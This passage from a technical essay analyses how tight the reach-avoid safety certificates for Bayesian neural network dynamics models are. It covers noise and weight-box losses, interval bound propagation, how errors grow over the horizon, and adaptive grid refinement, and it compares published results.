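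The method often loses more by using the worst noise value in the allowed range, however unlikely, than by cutting off the tails. Suppose the cells 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 of a one-variable system have $K_{k+1}$ values of 0.5, 0.9 and 1, with zero elsewhere. The network's output lies between 1.4 and 1.6 for every weight vector, and the noise has $\sigma = 0.3$. With $\eta = 0.99$, the successor box runs from 0.63 to 2.37 and overlaps the cell where $K_{k+1} = 0.5$, so the bound is $0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.495$. But the next state lands below 1 with a probability of at most 0.09, and the true average of $K_{k+1}$ is at least 0.866.

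In this example a lower $\eta$ helps. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the successor box fits between 1 and 2, $\eta$ is 0.818, and the bound rises to $0.818 \times 0.9 = 0.736$. Splitting the noise into pieces works better still. For the pieces from $-1.4$ to $-0.4$, from $-0.4$ to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 1.4, the worst values of $K_{k+1}$ are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Weighting each by the probability of its piece gives

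$$0.091 \times 0.5 + 0.818 \times 0.9 + 0.091 \times 0.9 \approx 0.864,$$

almost the exact value.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) uses this calculation for systems with known equations. It divides the noise into a uniform grid of pieces plus one piece for the tail, and proves that the weighted sum is a valid lower bound. For a vehicle with three state variables and a state grid fixed at about 27,000 regions, increasing the number of noise pieces from 37 to 65 to 101 raised the average lower bound over 100 randomly chosen starting regions from 0.411 to 0.605 to 0.707. Simulated runs succeeded about 91% of the time. Computing the controller and its guarantees took 10.6, 14.2 and 24.4 minutes, respectively.

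Methods for ordinary networks with Gaussian noise, such as the one that Steven Adams and colleagues published in 2022, can integrate the noise exactly, because all the randomness is in the noise. If the network's output is $y$, the next state lands in a cell with lower corner $l$ and upper corner $u$ with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i - y_i}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_i - y_i}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

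where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Each factor depends on one coordinate of $y$ and is smallest at one end of that coordinate's range, so a box around the output immediately gives a lower limit on the probability.

A BNN certificate could do the same inside each weight box. The proof by Wicker and colleagues passes through the necessary noise integral before replacing it with the worst case. Keeping the integral would give

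$$K_k(q) = \sum_j P(\hat{H}_j)\, \min_{y \in Y_j} \mathbb{E}\big[K_{k+1}(y + v)\big],$$

where $P(\hat{H}_j)$ is the posterior mass of the $j$-th weight box, $Y_j$ encloses the outputs of its networks, and $v$ is now the noise. The cost is another exponential in the dimension. In a temperature-control benchmark, Gracia and Lahijanian needed 17, 65 and 257 noise pieces for two, three and four rooms, which is four pieces per axis plus the tail. Twelve axes would need about 17 million. For larger systems, one could split the noise only along the one or two axes where $K_{k+1}$ changes most, and keep a single wide range on the others.

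### Weights

Suppose the posterior is Gaussian with independent weights, which is the most common form of variational inference. A box that extends $c$ standard deviations either side of the mean in each of $n_w$ weights has posterior mass

$$\big(2\Phi(c) - 1\big)^{n_w}.$$

This is the same kind of product as $\eta^n$, but with hundreds of factors instead of a few. The next table uses the puck network's 554 weights and biases. The algorithm centres its boxes on random draws from the posterior rather than on the posterior mean, so the last column estimates the mass of a box around a typical draw.

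| Half-width $c$ | Mass, centred on the mean | Mass, centred on a typical draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 \times 10^{-12}$ | about $10^{-47}$ |
| 3 | 0.22 | about $10^{-9}$ |
| 4 | 0.97 | about 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | about 0.8 |

The difference between the columns is large because a typical draw is off-centre in nearly every coordinate, and the small losses multiply 554 times. Centring the first box on the posterior mean has no drawback, and the guarantee holds wherever the boxes are.

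A box therefore has to be four or five standard deviations wide in each direction before it holds a useful share of the posterior, and that width makes the threshold test harder to pass. For example, suppose each of the 50 hidden units feeding the puck network's output layer is about 0.5 and each output weight has a standard deviation of 0.001. Interval arithmetic allows all 50 weights and the bias to take their worst values together, so at $c = 4$ the output can move by $0.004 \times (50 \times 0.5 + 1) = 0.104$ either way. The successor box is then at least 0.2 wide, or ten position cells, before the state, the noise or the first layer adds anything. The 51 random errors actually mostly cancel, and the output has a standard deviation of only 0.0037.

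Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) measured an example of this effect in *BNN-DP*. They used the 2021 method of Leonard Berrada and colleagues to bound the average output of a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, trained on a noisy sine curve. That method cuts off each weight's distribution at a chosen number of standard deviations and considers the worst combination of the remaining weights. The bounds were $-1.68$ and 0.59 with a cut at one standard deviation, and $-7.07$ and 9.31 with a cut at three, which is too wide to be of much use for a sine curve.

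Wicker and colleagues use a union of many boxes instead of a single wide one. A union can follow the shape of the safe weight set more closely, but it needs a great many boxes if each holds little of the posterior. At $c = 2$ no box holds more than $6 \times 10^{-12}$ of the posterior, so a total mass of 0.3 would need at least 48 billion of them. Boxes of useful width usually overlap, and the sum must count each weight vector only once. With $c = 4$, boxes around two independent draws are disjoint in fewer than one in 100,000 pairs. Removing the overlap exactly is awkward because cutting one box out of another in 554 dimensions can leave up to 1,108 smaller boxes. Dropping every box that overlaps an earlier one is simple and sound, but at this width it would usually leave just one box.

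On the 23-variable car robot, Wicker and colleagues found that testing more posterior draws considerably improved the one-step bound. Wider weight boxes also improved it, though they warn that overly wide boxes make it worse. Their 2021 puck network had 64 hidden units and 708 weights, and its average certificate was 0.96 with a policy trained for the bound. A few thousand boxes of three standard deviations around posterior draws would hold far less than a millionth of that network's posterior probability. If the certificate used exact box masses, the boxes must have been considerably wider than that, and the posterior narrow enough that they still passed the test.

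A posterior made of sampled networks avoids these problems. The HMC posterior is a list of 500 weight vectors for two of the puck's courses and 250 for the third. The method can test each vector as a single point, so interval arithmetic only has to cover the cell, the action and the noise, as it would for an ordinary network. This takes one pass per sample for each cell and time step, and the number of passes does not grow with the number of weights.

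The guarantee then covers a model that picks one of these 500 networks at random at each step. It is exact for that model, but the true posterior may put weight on networks that are not on the list. Extending the guarantee to the posterior the samples were drawn from requires a statistical argument. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) takes this approach for image classifiers. It checks sampled networks with tools for ordinary networks and estimates the share that are robust, with an error guarantee fixed in advance.

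For a reach-avoid table, the statistical error has to hold for every entry simultaneously. With $n_s$ independent samples and $M$ estimated masses, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{2 n_s}}$$

on all of them, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. The puck's 30,625 cells over 50 steps make about 1.5 million masses. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 500 samples the error is 0.13 per mass, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 86,000 samples. The samples would also have to be fresh at every time step, because the test at step $k$ depends on a table computed from the samples at step $k+1$. HMC samples are correlated and follow the posterior only approximately, so the real requirement is probably higher.

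Another option is to change the model. Adams and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Mathias Lechner and colleagues that truncates the posterior to a safe region of weight space. If the deployed model draws weights only from that region, the bound loses no probability mass to weights outside it. But the truncated model leaves out some of the uncertainty found in training, so a high certified probability for it is weaker evidence about the real system.

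### Depth and width

Interval bound propagation keeps a separate range for each unit and discards how the units are related. For example, suppose two hidden units both compute the input $x$, which lies between 0 and 0.1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but the computed range is $-0.1$ to 0.1. Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and again combines them without accounting for how the units are related.

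The overestimate from interval arithmetic grows quickly with depth. Suppose each layer has 12 units, with weights of size 0.5 and random sign. If each input to a layer can be off by $r$, interval arithmetic bounds the error in the weighted sum by $12 \times 0.5r = 6r$. Independent errors of the same size would typically add up to $\sqrt{12} \times 0.5r \approx 1.7r$. The bound is therefore too large by a factor of about 3.5 per layer, or 12 after two layers and over 40 after three. This is only a rough guide, because errors that come from the same cell are not independent.

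Wicker and colleagues tested depth on half of the state space of the puck's first obstacle course, with 12 units per layer and the same grid and number of posterior samples for each network. The average bound was 0.811 for one hidden layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Taking more samples for the three-layer network raised its average to 0.867 and increased the running time by a factor of 1.5. Many states whose bound had been zero now had one above 0.6.

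Given the last figure, much of the drop from 0.811 to 0.621 must have come from posterior mass that the search did not reach, which the bound counts as failure. More samples would not have recovered a drop caused entirely by loose intervals. The number of weights also rises with depth, from 136 to 292 to 448, so boxes of a given width hold less mass. The one- and two-layer networks did not get the extra samples, and each network had its own training run and its own (similar) policy, so the experiment doesn't show how depth affects the bound at equal effort. It does show that three small layers are manageable. Adams and colleagues tested *BNN-DP* on three-layer networks with up to 256 units per layer, but the published reach-avoid experiments contain nothing comparable.

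The 12-dimensional puck test with up to 1,000 hidden units covered only one step, so it does not show that a network that wide could support a certificate over a full grid. If the 12 dimensions are positions, velocities and forces on four axes, the largest network has 21,008 weights and biases. With a Gaussian posterior, a box of four standard deviations around the mean would hold 0.26 of the mass, and a box of five would hold 0.99. The box needs to be only slightly wider than for 554 weights.

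The wider layer's effect on the output range matters more. A sum over 1,000 units has 20 times as many terms as a sum over 50, but in these experiments the prior standard deviation of the weights shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. If the posterior scales the same way, the range that interval arithmetic computes still grows with the square root of the width, about 4.5-fold from 50 to 1,000 units, while the true spread of the output stays about the same.

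### Tighter bounds for a single step

Verifiers of ordinary networks often get exact answers by translating the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. Batten and colleagues explain that this does not carry over directly to BNNs because the weights are variables too. Passing through several layers multiplies the weights together, producing polynomial terms that a linear program cannot express.

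Their own algorithms instead improve the search for safe weights. They expand a weight box step by step, guided by the network's gradient, whereas the original method gives every box the same fixed margin. This search could replace the sampling of boxes in the reach-avoid algorithm without changing the backward recursion, and it works with any method of checking a box. The reported gain of up to 40% is for image classifiers, so the gain for dynamics models is unknown. Even a modest gain in one-step mass could matter, because the recursion multiplies these masses over the horizon.

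The method of Berrada and colleagues gives tighter ranges than interval bound propagation but needs weights with bounded distributions. For a Gaussian posterior it must cut off the tails, and its result covers only the part that remains. For two hidden layers of 48 units and a cut at three standard deviations, Adams and colleagues put that part at 0.1% of the posterior. The product formula above gives about the same figure, since such a network with one input and one output has 2,497 weights and $0.9973^{2497} \approx 0.001$. A reach-avoid bound would have to count the other 99.9% of the posterior as failure.

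*BNN-DP* does not use weight boxes. It treats the layers of the network like time steps and works backwards from the output. Let $U_\ell(z)$ be the average output given that the units in layer $\ell$ have the values $z$. Then

$$U_{\ell-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W}\big[U_\ell(\phi(Wz))\big],$$

where $W$ holds the random weights between the two layers (the biases are left out here) and $\phi$ is the activation function. For a fixed $z$ and Gaussian weights, each weighted sum in $Wz$ is itself Gaussian. If it has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and $\phi$ is the common ReLU function $\max(0, \cdot)$, the average after activation is

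$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\mu^2/(2s^2)}.$$

The method bounds such expressions above and below with piecewise linear functions and propagates these bounds back to the input. The random errors of the individual weights can cancel in the average, but interval arithmetic computes its bounds as if they all reached their worst values together.

Adams and colleagues compared the two approaches on a standard dataset about an eight-link robot arm. They measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average output over a small box of inputs, so a smaller gap is better. The table shows some of the networks they tested.

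| Hidden layers × units | Input radius | *BNN-DP* | Berrada et al., cut at 3 standard deviations | Berrada et al., cut at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 × 64 | 0.001 | 0.070 | 10.8 | 31.3 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 | 9,421 |
| 3 × 64 | 0.0005 | 0.348 | 59,305 | 12,639 |
| 3 × 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | about 22 million | about 3.4 million |

*BNN-DP* took 13.2 seconds on average, against about 7.5 for the older method. Wicker and colleagues describe the older method's computation as exponential in the number of state variables, but it was evidently still feasible with eight inputs. The gains are large, though partly because the older method's ranges for deep networks are meaningless. The deeper networks also had much smaller input boxes, so the bounds loosen faster with depth than the rows show. For three layers of 256 units, even *BNN-DP*'s bounds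 are probably too loose to be informative about where a robot will go.

A more basic problem is that *BNN-DP* bounds the average output, which is not enough for a reach-avoid certificate. If half of the networks in the posterior send a puck past the left side of an obstacle and half past the right, the average next position may be inside the obstacle even though every run is safe. The average can also be safe when individual predictions are unsafe.

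It may be possible to adapt the method to reach-avoid bounds. The recursion can also average a function $h$ of the output, and Adams and colleagues note that other choices of $h$ are possible as long as one can enclose them between linear functions. Here $h(y)$ would be the expected value of $K_{k+1}$ after adding noise to the output $y$. A single calculation would then average over both weights and noise, without the factor $\eta^n$ or weight boxes. Neither *BNN-DP* nor the two papers on reach-avoid certificates tries this.

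The classification results suggest that the improvement would be smaller than in the table. In classification, $h$ is the softmax function, which turns outputs into class probabilities and is nonlinear, as $K_{k+1}$ would be. On two image datasets, *BNN-DP* certified input changes 1.1 to 2.1 times as large as those the older method certified with its cut at three standard deviations.

Running time is also a problem. At an average of 13.2 seconds per bound, 30,625 cells and 50 time steps would take about 234 days on the eight-core machine that Adams and colleagues used. That average includes networks much larger than the puck's, so the puck's should be faster. But a value function with obstacles has many more steps and edges than a softmax, and each one loosens the linear enclosures or requires more pieces.

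## How losses accumulate over the horizon

The backward recursion multiplies one-step bounds together, so a small loss at each step can remove most of the certified probability over fifty steps. Part of the decline over a long horizon is real risk, which a better method would not remove.

### Real risk and added gap

For a fixed starting state and a policy that does not change with time, the exact reach-avoid probability never falls as the horizon $N$ grows, because every run that succeeds within 50 steps also succeeds within 60. The probability is usually lower for states far from the goal, since a longer route gives more chances to hit an obstacle. The probability of staying safe for $N$ steps, with no goal to end the run, falls as $N$ grows.

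The real risk also depends on whether the model redraws its weights at every step or draws them once. Suppose that in some region 1% of the posterior sends the puck into an obstacle at each step. If the model redraws its weights every time, a puck that spends 50 steps there survives with probability $0.99^{50} = 0.605$. If the model drew its weights once and the same 1% were bad at every step, the probability would be 0.99. Redrawing can also make a model look too safe, because independent steering errors partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while an error that repeats at every step grows in proportion to the number of steps.

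The certified bound adds its own losses to this. For a safe state $x$ in cell $q$, define the gap added at step $k$ as

$$g_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[K_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\big] - K_k(q),$$

where $K_{k+1}$ is applied to the cell that contains the next state and is zero for unsafe states. This is the difference between the true average of the next table and the number that the method certifies. Subtracting the recursion for $K$ from the one for $V$, and repeating this to the end of the run, gives

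$$V_0(x_0) - K_0(q_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1} g_k(x_k)\Big],$$

where $q_0$ is the cell of the starting state and $\tau$ is the step at which the run enters the goal, becomes unsafe or reaches $N$. (This assumes that every cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside the goal.) The total gap is the expected sum of the one-step gaps along the route, so it depends on how long the system travels before it arrives. A state next to the goal can have a good bound even when the horizon is very long.

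### The ceiling set by the noise factor

The noise factor $\eta^n$ lowers the bound at every step outside the goal. A cell that needs one step has a bound of at most $\eta^n$. A cell that needs two steps can only use the values of cells that are one step away, so its bound is at most $\eta^n \cdot \eta^n$. By induction, a cell that needs $T$ steps satisfies

$$K_0(q) \le \eta^{nT}.$$

Like the one-step cap, this ceiling holds even for a perfect network on an infinitely fine grid. The method uses the worst cell that a successor box touches, so if some allowed outcomes arrive sooner than others, the slowest one determines $T$.

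The table gives the ceiling for four state variables and the $\eta$ that would keep it at 0.95.

| Steps needed, $T$ | Ceiling at $\eta = 0.99$ | $\eta$ for a ceiling of 0.95 | Noise range in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.9873 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.669 | 0.9987 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 0.134 | 0.99974 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 0.0003 | 0.99994 | 4.0 |

As with a single step, raising $\eta$ reduces the loss with little extra computation when the noise is small compared with the cells, while integrating over the noise is better when the noise is large. A long horizon changes little, because the range needed for a fixed ceiling grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $nT$.

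Losses from the weights multiply in the same way. If the search finds at most a share $p$ of the posterior for any cell, the ceiling becomes $(p\,\eta^n)^T$. With $p = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.99$, it is 0.01 after 50 steps. For a posterior of 500 sampled networks, one network that fails the test at every step multiplies the ceiling by 0.998 per step, which lowers it by about 10% over 50 steps.

Statistical guarantees also need more samples over a longer horizon. In the previous section, about 86,000 samples brought the error on each estimated mass down to 0.01. Even if every estimated mass were 1, subtracting this error would leave 0.99 per step, and the product over 50 steps would be only 0.605. Limiting the total loss to 5% means keeping the error to about 0.001 per step. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 8.6 million samples, because the number grows with the square of the horizon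 $T$. If every sampled network passes the test, an exact binomial bound needs only about 17,000 samples, and that number grows in proportion to $T$.

### Published averages against the ceiling

For the puck, $T$ is much smaller than the 50-step horizon. If certification used the 35-by-35 position grid with cells 0.02 wide, the area is 0.7 across. By the puck's equations of motion, a puck that starts at rest and accelerates at full force crosses it in nine steps, and the ceiling for nine steps at $\eta = 0.99$ is 0.70.

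Wicker and colleagues report the average bound over all states and the coverage, which is the share of states with a bound above zero. Dividing the average bound by the coverage gives the average bound among covered states.

| Policy | Course | Average bound | Coverage | Average among covered states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | V1 | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 |
| Learned | V2 | 0.192 | 0.484 | 0.40 |
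| Learned | Zigzag | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.98 |
| Trained for the bound | V1 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 |
| Trained for the bound | V2 | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.96 |
| Trained for the bound | Zigzag | 0.710 | 0.910 | 0.78 |

Two of these values are above 0.961, the ceiling for a single step. Goal cells have a bound of 1 and would raise the average if it included them, but this can't explain the improved policy's value on V1. Even if every other covered cell were one step from the goal and had the highest possible bound, goal cells would have to make up about a third of all states to produce that value. Every policy on V1 would then average at least 0.3, but the learned policy averages 0.212.

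So at least one of the stated conditions probably did not hold. The runs may have used an $\eta$ above 0.99, the software may not have applied the noise factor everywhere, or the two averages may cover different sets of states. The papers do not give enough information to tell which. The formula in the theorem on improved policies also multiplies each band's mass by the band's upper edge instead of its lower edge. This is most likely an indexing error, because the algorithm for a given policy uses the lower edge. With two bands, the formula as printed would make the factor 1 at every step, so no loss would carry over from one step to the next and the result would not be a lower bound.

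The conference paper raises a similar question. For the puck on the open plane with $N = 30$, Wicker and colleagues describe bounds close to 1 at states an "order of magnitude" of time steps from the goal. If that means about ten steps, the ceiling at $\eta = 0.99$ is 0.67. Their average of 0.9595 for the puck, over states near the goal, is just below the one-step ceiling.

### Products, union bounds and the recursion

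Two simpler methods turn one-step guarantees into a guarantee for a whole run. If the next step succeeds with probability at least $p$ from every state the system may be in, a run of $N$ steps succeeds with probability at least $p^N$. A union bound instead adds the failure probabilities and gives a lower bound of $1 - N(1-p)$.

| Success per step | Steps | Product | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
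| 0.99 | 50 | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.905 | 0.90 |

The product and the union bound agree closely while the total loss is small. The union bound is weaker, but it requires only the overall failure probability at each step and holds even if failures at different steps are related. It is therefore safer for a model that keeps one set of weights for the whole trajectory. For example, 1% of the networks could fail at the first step, a different 1% at the second, and so on, leaving exactly half after 50 steps. The product would then be too high. Methods that enclose a single trajectory in a tube also use the union bound.

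Both rules apply the worst success rate at every step, while the backward recursion keeps a separate value for each cell. Suppose a route of 50 steps has three steps through a narrow gap, each with a 1% risk, and no risk elsewhere. The product rule uses the worst rate for all 50 steps and gives $0.99^{50} = 0.605$. The recursion can give $0.99^3 = 0.970$. If only a tenth of the runs go through the gap and the rest take a safe detour, it can give $0.1 \times 0.970 + 0.9 = 0.997$.

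With a fixed $\eta$, the BNN method loses much of this advantage because the factor $\eta^n$ applies in every cell outside the goal. For four variables at $\eta = 0.99$, the certified probability shrinks by 3.9% per step even when the puck is in open space.

### What a single threshold costs

With a single threshold $v_1$, each weight box contributes either $v_1$ or nothing, which can make the bound much looser. Suppose half of the posterior leads to cells with a value of 0.9 and the other half to cells with a value of 0.8. Ignoring noise, the average is 0.85. The heuristic sets $v_1$ to the highest value nearby, 0.9, so only half of the posterior counts and the bound is 0.45. A threshold of 0.8 would have given a bound of 0.8. If the same pattern occurs at every step, the heuristic halves the bound each time.

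The loss is also large for a system that makes progress slowly. Suppose a system has four state variables, and one of its cells is next to the goal. At each step, 10% of the posterior moves every state in the cell into the goal, and the other 90% keeps the state in the cell. The true probability of success approaches 1 as the horizon grows. With a single threshold of 1, the bound counts only the 10% and stays at 0.1. Adding a band for the weights that keep the state in the cell lets the bound rise with the horizon.

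| Horizon | True probability | One threshold, $\eta = 0.99$ | Extra band, $\eta = 0.99$ | Extra band, $\eta = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.096 | 0.544 | 0.650 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.096 | 0.709 | 0.991 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.096 | 0.709 | 0.996 |

The fourth column shows why waiting to arrive lowers the bound so much at a low noise level. In each step the system has only a 10% chance of arriving, but the bound loses 3.9% whether it arrives or not. The last column assumes that the slightly wider successor boxes still pass the tests.

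Equally spaced bands would fix part of the problem but add a rounding error. With $n_p$ bands, each step can lose up to $1/n_p$, so limiting this loss to 0.05 over 50 steps would take 1,000 bands. A simpler solution is to drop the bands and give each weight box the smallest value its successor box touches:

$$K_k(q) = \eta^n \sum_j P(\hat H_j)\, \min_{q' \in Q_j} K_{k+1}(q'),$$

where $P(\hat H_j)$ is the posterior mass of the $j$-th box and $Q_j$ is the set of cells its successor box touches, with unsafe states counting as zero. The proof stays the same, and the method needs no more passes through the network, because the threshold test already has to look at these cells. Wicker and colleagues already use this minimum to score actions, though not to compute the certificate.

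The heuristic can also lower the bound when more time is allowed. Suppose every weight box from a cell leads to cells A and B, with 60% of the mass leading to A alone, and both cells have a value of 0.8. Ignoring noise, the bound is 0.8. If one more step raises A to 0.9 and leaves B unchanged, the threshold rises to 0.9, only 60% of the mass passes, and the bound drops to 0.54. For a policy that does not change with time, keeping the larger of the old and new values prevents this, since a bound for a short horizon is also valid for a longer one.

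### Grid error in older methods

Before the BNN work, the usual approach was to replace each cell with one representative point. This turns the system into a finite Markov chain, whose reach-avoid probability one can compute exactly. A separate theorem bounds the difference between this probability and the original system's. Alessandro Abate and colleagues published such a bound in 2010, and Sadegh Soudjani and Abate improved it in 2013 with grids that adapt to the system.

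The argument assumes that the probability density of the next state changes by at most $h\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$ when the current state changes from $x$ to $x'$ (a Lipschitz condition). The value function never exceeds 1, so moving the current state within a cell of diameter $\delta$ changes the average by at most $h\,\delta\,L$, where $L$ is the volume of the state space. Averaging over the next state cannot enlarge an error already in the later table, so the errors at most add up, and the total over $N$ steps is at most

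$$N \cdot h \cdot \delta \cdot L.$$

The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states the bound in this form. *FAUST²* (2014), a software tool for building such chains, multiplies its one-step error by the number of steps, which corresponds to replacing every $g_k$ in the sum above by its worst value over the whole state space. The user can set the largest acceptable total error.

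A longer horizon therefore requires a finer grid. Keeping the same error over a horizon 50 times as long requires cells 50 times narrower, which for four state variables means $50^4$, or 6.25 million, times as many cells. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) notes that the Lipschitz assumption also limits which systems qualify. Gaussian noise satisfies it if the dynamics are smooth enough, but $h$ grows as $1/\sigma^{n+1}$, so halving $\sigma$ in four dimensions multiplies the error bound by 32. This kind of error does not always grow linearly with the horizon. In *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015), which follows the distribution of the state forward in time, the factor in front of $\delta$ depends on the time step and on another constant of the model.

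### Error inside the transition probabilities

With an interval Markov decision process, each step of the calculation uses the worst transition probabilities that fit the intervals and sum to 1, so there is no error to subtract at the end. Errors still accumulate, but the result always lies between 0 and 1, and the error in each cell is weighted by the probability of visiting that cell.

*Efficiency through Uncertainty* (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with FAUST² on a linear system with two state variables that had to stay in a square. With a horizon of two steps and 361 cells, the gap between the upper and lower interval bounds was 0.211, while the FAUST² error was 1, the largest possible value. With 3,721 cells, the gap was 0.068 and the FAUST² error was 0.832. As the horizon grew, the FAUST² error kept rising, while the gap eventually shrank to zero. *Data-Driven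 Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* gives the same reason for preferring intervals, that accumulated error bounds can become too conservative over long horizons.

Cauchi and colleagues also report gaps of about 0.003 between the upper and lower bounds over 50 steps for systems with up to 11 variables, using cells half as wide as the safe range. Such small gaps are hard to reconcile with their description. If the noise has unit variance before scaling, a state at the edge of the safe range leaves it in one step with probability about 0.3, while a state at the centre almost never does, and both belong to the same cell. The bounds should be far apart after 50 steps, so this result is weak evidence that coarse grids suffice in high dimensions.

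The BNN recursion also places the error inside the transitions, so its bound never becomes negative, but it is more conservative about unproven probability. Suppose the method has shown that 90% of the probability goes to cells with a value of 0.9. The recursion counts the remaining 10% as failure and returns 0.81. If upper limits on the transition probabilities also guaranteed that this 10% can only reach cells with a value of at least 0.7, the bound would be $0.81 + 0.07 = 0.88$. For a BNN, this would require upper limits on the posterior mass that leads to low-value cells, in addition to the lower limits the method already computes.

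### Very long horizons

For reach-avoid problems with a fixed policy, a longer horizon may need no extra computation once the table stops changing. If each weight box gets the smallest value it touches, a higher $K_{k+1}$ can never lower $K_k$. The values therefore never decrease from one backward step to the next, and because they cannot exceed 1, they approach a limit. The table after $j$ steps is a valid lower bound for every horizon of at least $j$, so the recursion can stop when further steps bring no useful gain. If the puck's table settled after 15 steps, the remaining 35 could be skipped, and certification would take under two hours instead of six.

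Cauchi and colleagues use this for a problem with no time limit. A system with two state variables and two modes had to avoid one region until it reached another. Their grid had 3,612 cells, and building the model and computing the policy took about 90 minutes. The gap between the bounds levelled off as the horizon grew, and finer grids made it level off at a lower value. A method whose error grows in proportion to $N$ cannot give a useful answer without a time limit.

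The bound can converge to a limit below the true probability. In the slow-progress example, the bound with the extra band converges to 0.709 at $\eta = 0.99$, although the true probability is 1. The ceiling $\eta^{nT}$ still applies to the limit.

Under Gaussian noise, the true probability of staying in a bounded region tends to zero as the horizon grows. From every state in the region, the noise has at least a fixed chance $p > 0$ of pushing the system out in the next step, so the probability of staying for $N$ steps is at most $(1-p)^N$. This is why the interval bounds of Cauchi and colleagues met at zero, even though their system was stable. The decline can be very slow. Suppose a policy returns four state variables to the centre of the safe region at every step, and the boundary is five standard deviations away on each side. The system then stays inside for 50 steps with probability 0.9999,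 and for a million steps with probability about 0.1. For this task, the BNN recursion with $\eta = 0.99$ would certify at most 0.134 after 50 steps and 0.0003 after 200.

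## Adaptive refinement and policies trained for the bound

A uniform grid spends most of its cells where larger ones would do just as well. Far from any obstacle the table $K_{k+1}$ hardly changes between neighbouring cells, so a wide successor box costs little. Near the edge of an obstacle, a successor box that is slightly too wide can turn a bound of 0.9 into zero. Adaptive refinement uses small cells only where they raise the bound:

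1. Start with a coarse grid and compute a lower and an upper bound on the reach-avoid probability of each cell.
2. Find the cells where the gap between the bounds does most harm to the starting states of interest.
3. Split those cells and recompute.
4. Stop when the remaining gaps are small enough or the time runs out.

The BNN recursion computes only a lower bound, but an upper bound needs no further passes through the network. It counts the largest value each successor box touches, and treats everything unproven as success:

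$$U_k(q) = \eta^n \sum_j P(\hat H_j) \max_{q' \in Q_j} U_{k+1}(q') + \Big(1 - \eta^n \sum_j P(\hat H_j)\Big).$$

Here $P(\hat H_j)$ is again the posterior mass of the $j$-th weight box, and $Q_j$ is the set of cells its successor box touches. The last term does not depend on the size of the cell. At $\eta = 0.99$ it is at least 0.039 for four state variables, so a loop that splits every cell until its gap is below 0.03 would never end. Recomputing the bound at the cell's centre point shows whether a split can help. If the bound there is no higher than for the whole cell, the loss comes from the noise, the weights or the later table, and smaller cells will not reduce it.

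### What stays valid after a split

The proof that $K_k$ is a lower bound holds for cells of any size and shape. When a cell splits, each piece can inherit the old entries at every time step, because a lower bound on the value function over the whole cell also holds on each piece. For a fixed policy, one can then recompute entries in any order and keep the larger of the old and new values, and the certificate remains valid even if this process stops partway.

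The grid can also differ between time steps, since computing $K_k$ only involves looking up values in $K_{k+1}$. This matters for long horizons because the edge of the region from which the system can still reach the target in time moves as $k$ changes, and a single grid would have to be fine everywhere that edge passes.

If the posterior masses are estimated from samples, the samples used to choose where to split should not also be used to estimate the final masses, unless the error bound covers every grid the refinement loop might have produced. This problem does not arise when the model is defined as a fixed list of sampled networks, because the masses are then exact.

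### Which cells to split

*StocHy* (Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate, 2019), a software tool for stochastic systems with known equations, offers two versions of the refinement loop. The older one, from Sadegh Soudjani and Alessandro Abate, splits the cells with the largest local error (from the Lipschitz bound in the previous section) until the global error is small enough. The resulting model is smaller than one built on a uniform grid but takes longer to build. The other version works on IMDPs, where a cell's error is the gap between its upper and lower bounds. It splits every cell whose gap exceeds a tolerance, along all axes at once, and repeats until none does.

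Splitting along all axes gives four pieces in two dimensions but 4,096 in twelve. Splitting only the axis that contributes most to the width of the successor box takes less computation. For the puck, the next positions from one cell span 0.048. Halving the cell in velocity reduces this span to 0.034, while halving it in position reduces it to 0.038, so velocity should be split first. For a network, one trial pass per axis would give the same comparison. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* also names dimension-dependent gridding as a way to scale its algorithms.

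Part of a cell's gap can come from the cells it leads to, and splitting those cells may then reduce the gap more than splitting the cell itself. The formula in the previous section writes the total gap as the expected sum of one-step gaps along a run. This suggests ranking cells for splitting by their one-step gap times the probability that a run from the starting state visits them, rather than by their whole gap. Plain simulation is enough to estimate that probability, because an error in the ranking wastes time but cannot make the bound invalid.

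The bounds can also agree almost perfectly without certifying anything. The largest *StocHy* experiment has 12 state variables, 8,190 cells and a gap of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ between the bounds, but the task is to stay in a bounded region forever under Gaussian noise, which has probability zero. Cauchi and colleagues attribute the small error partly to the system's contracting dynamics and do not discuss the probabilities themselves.

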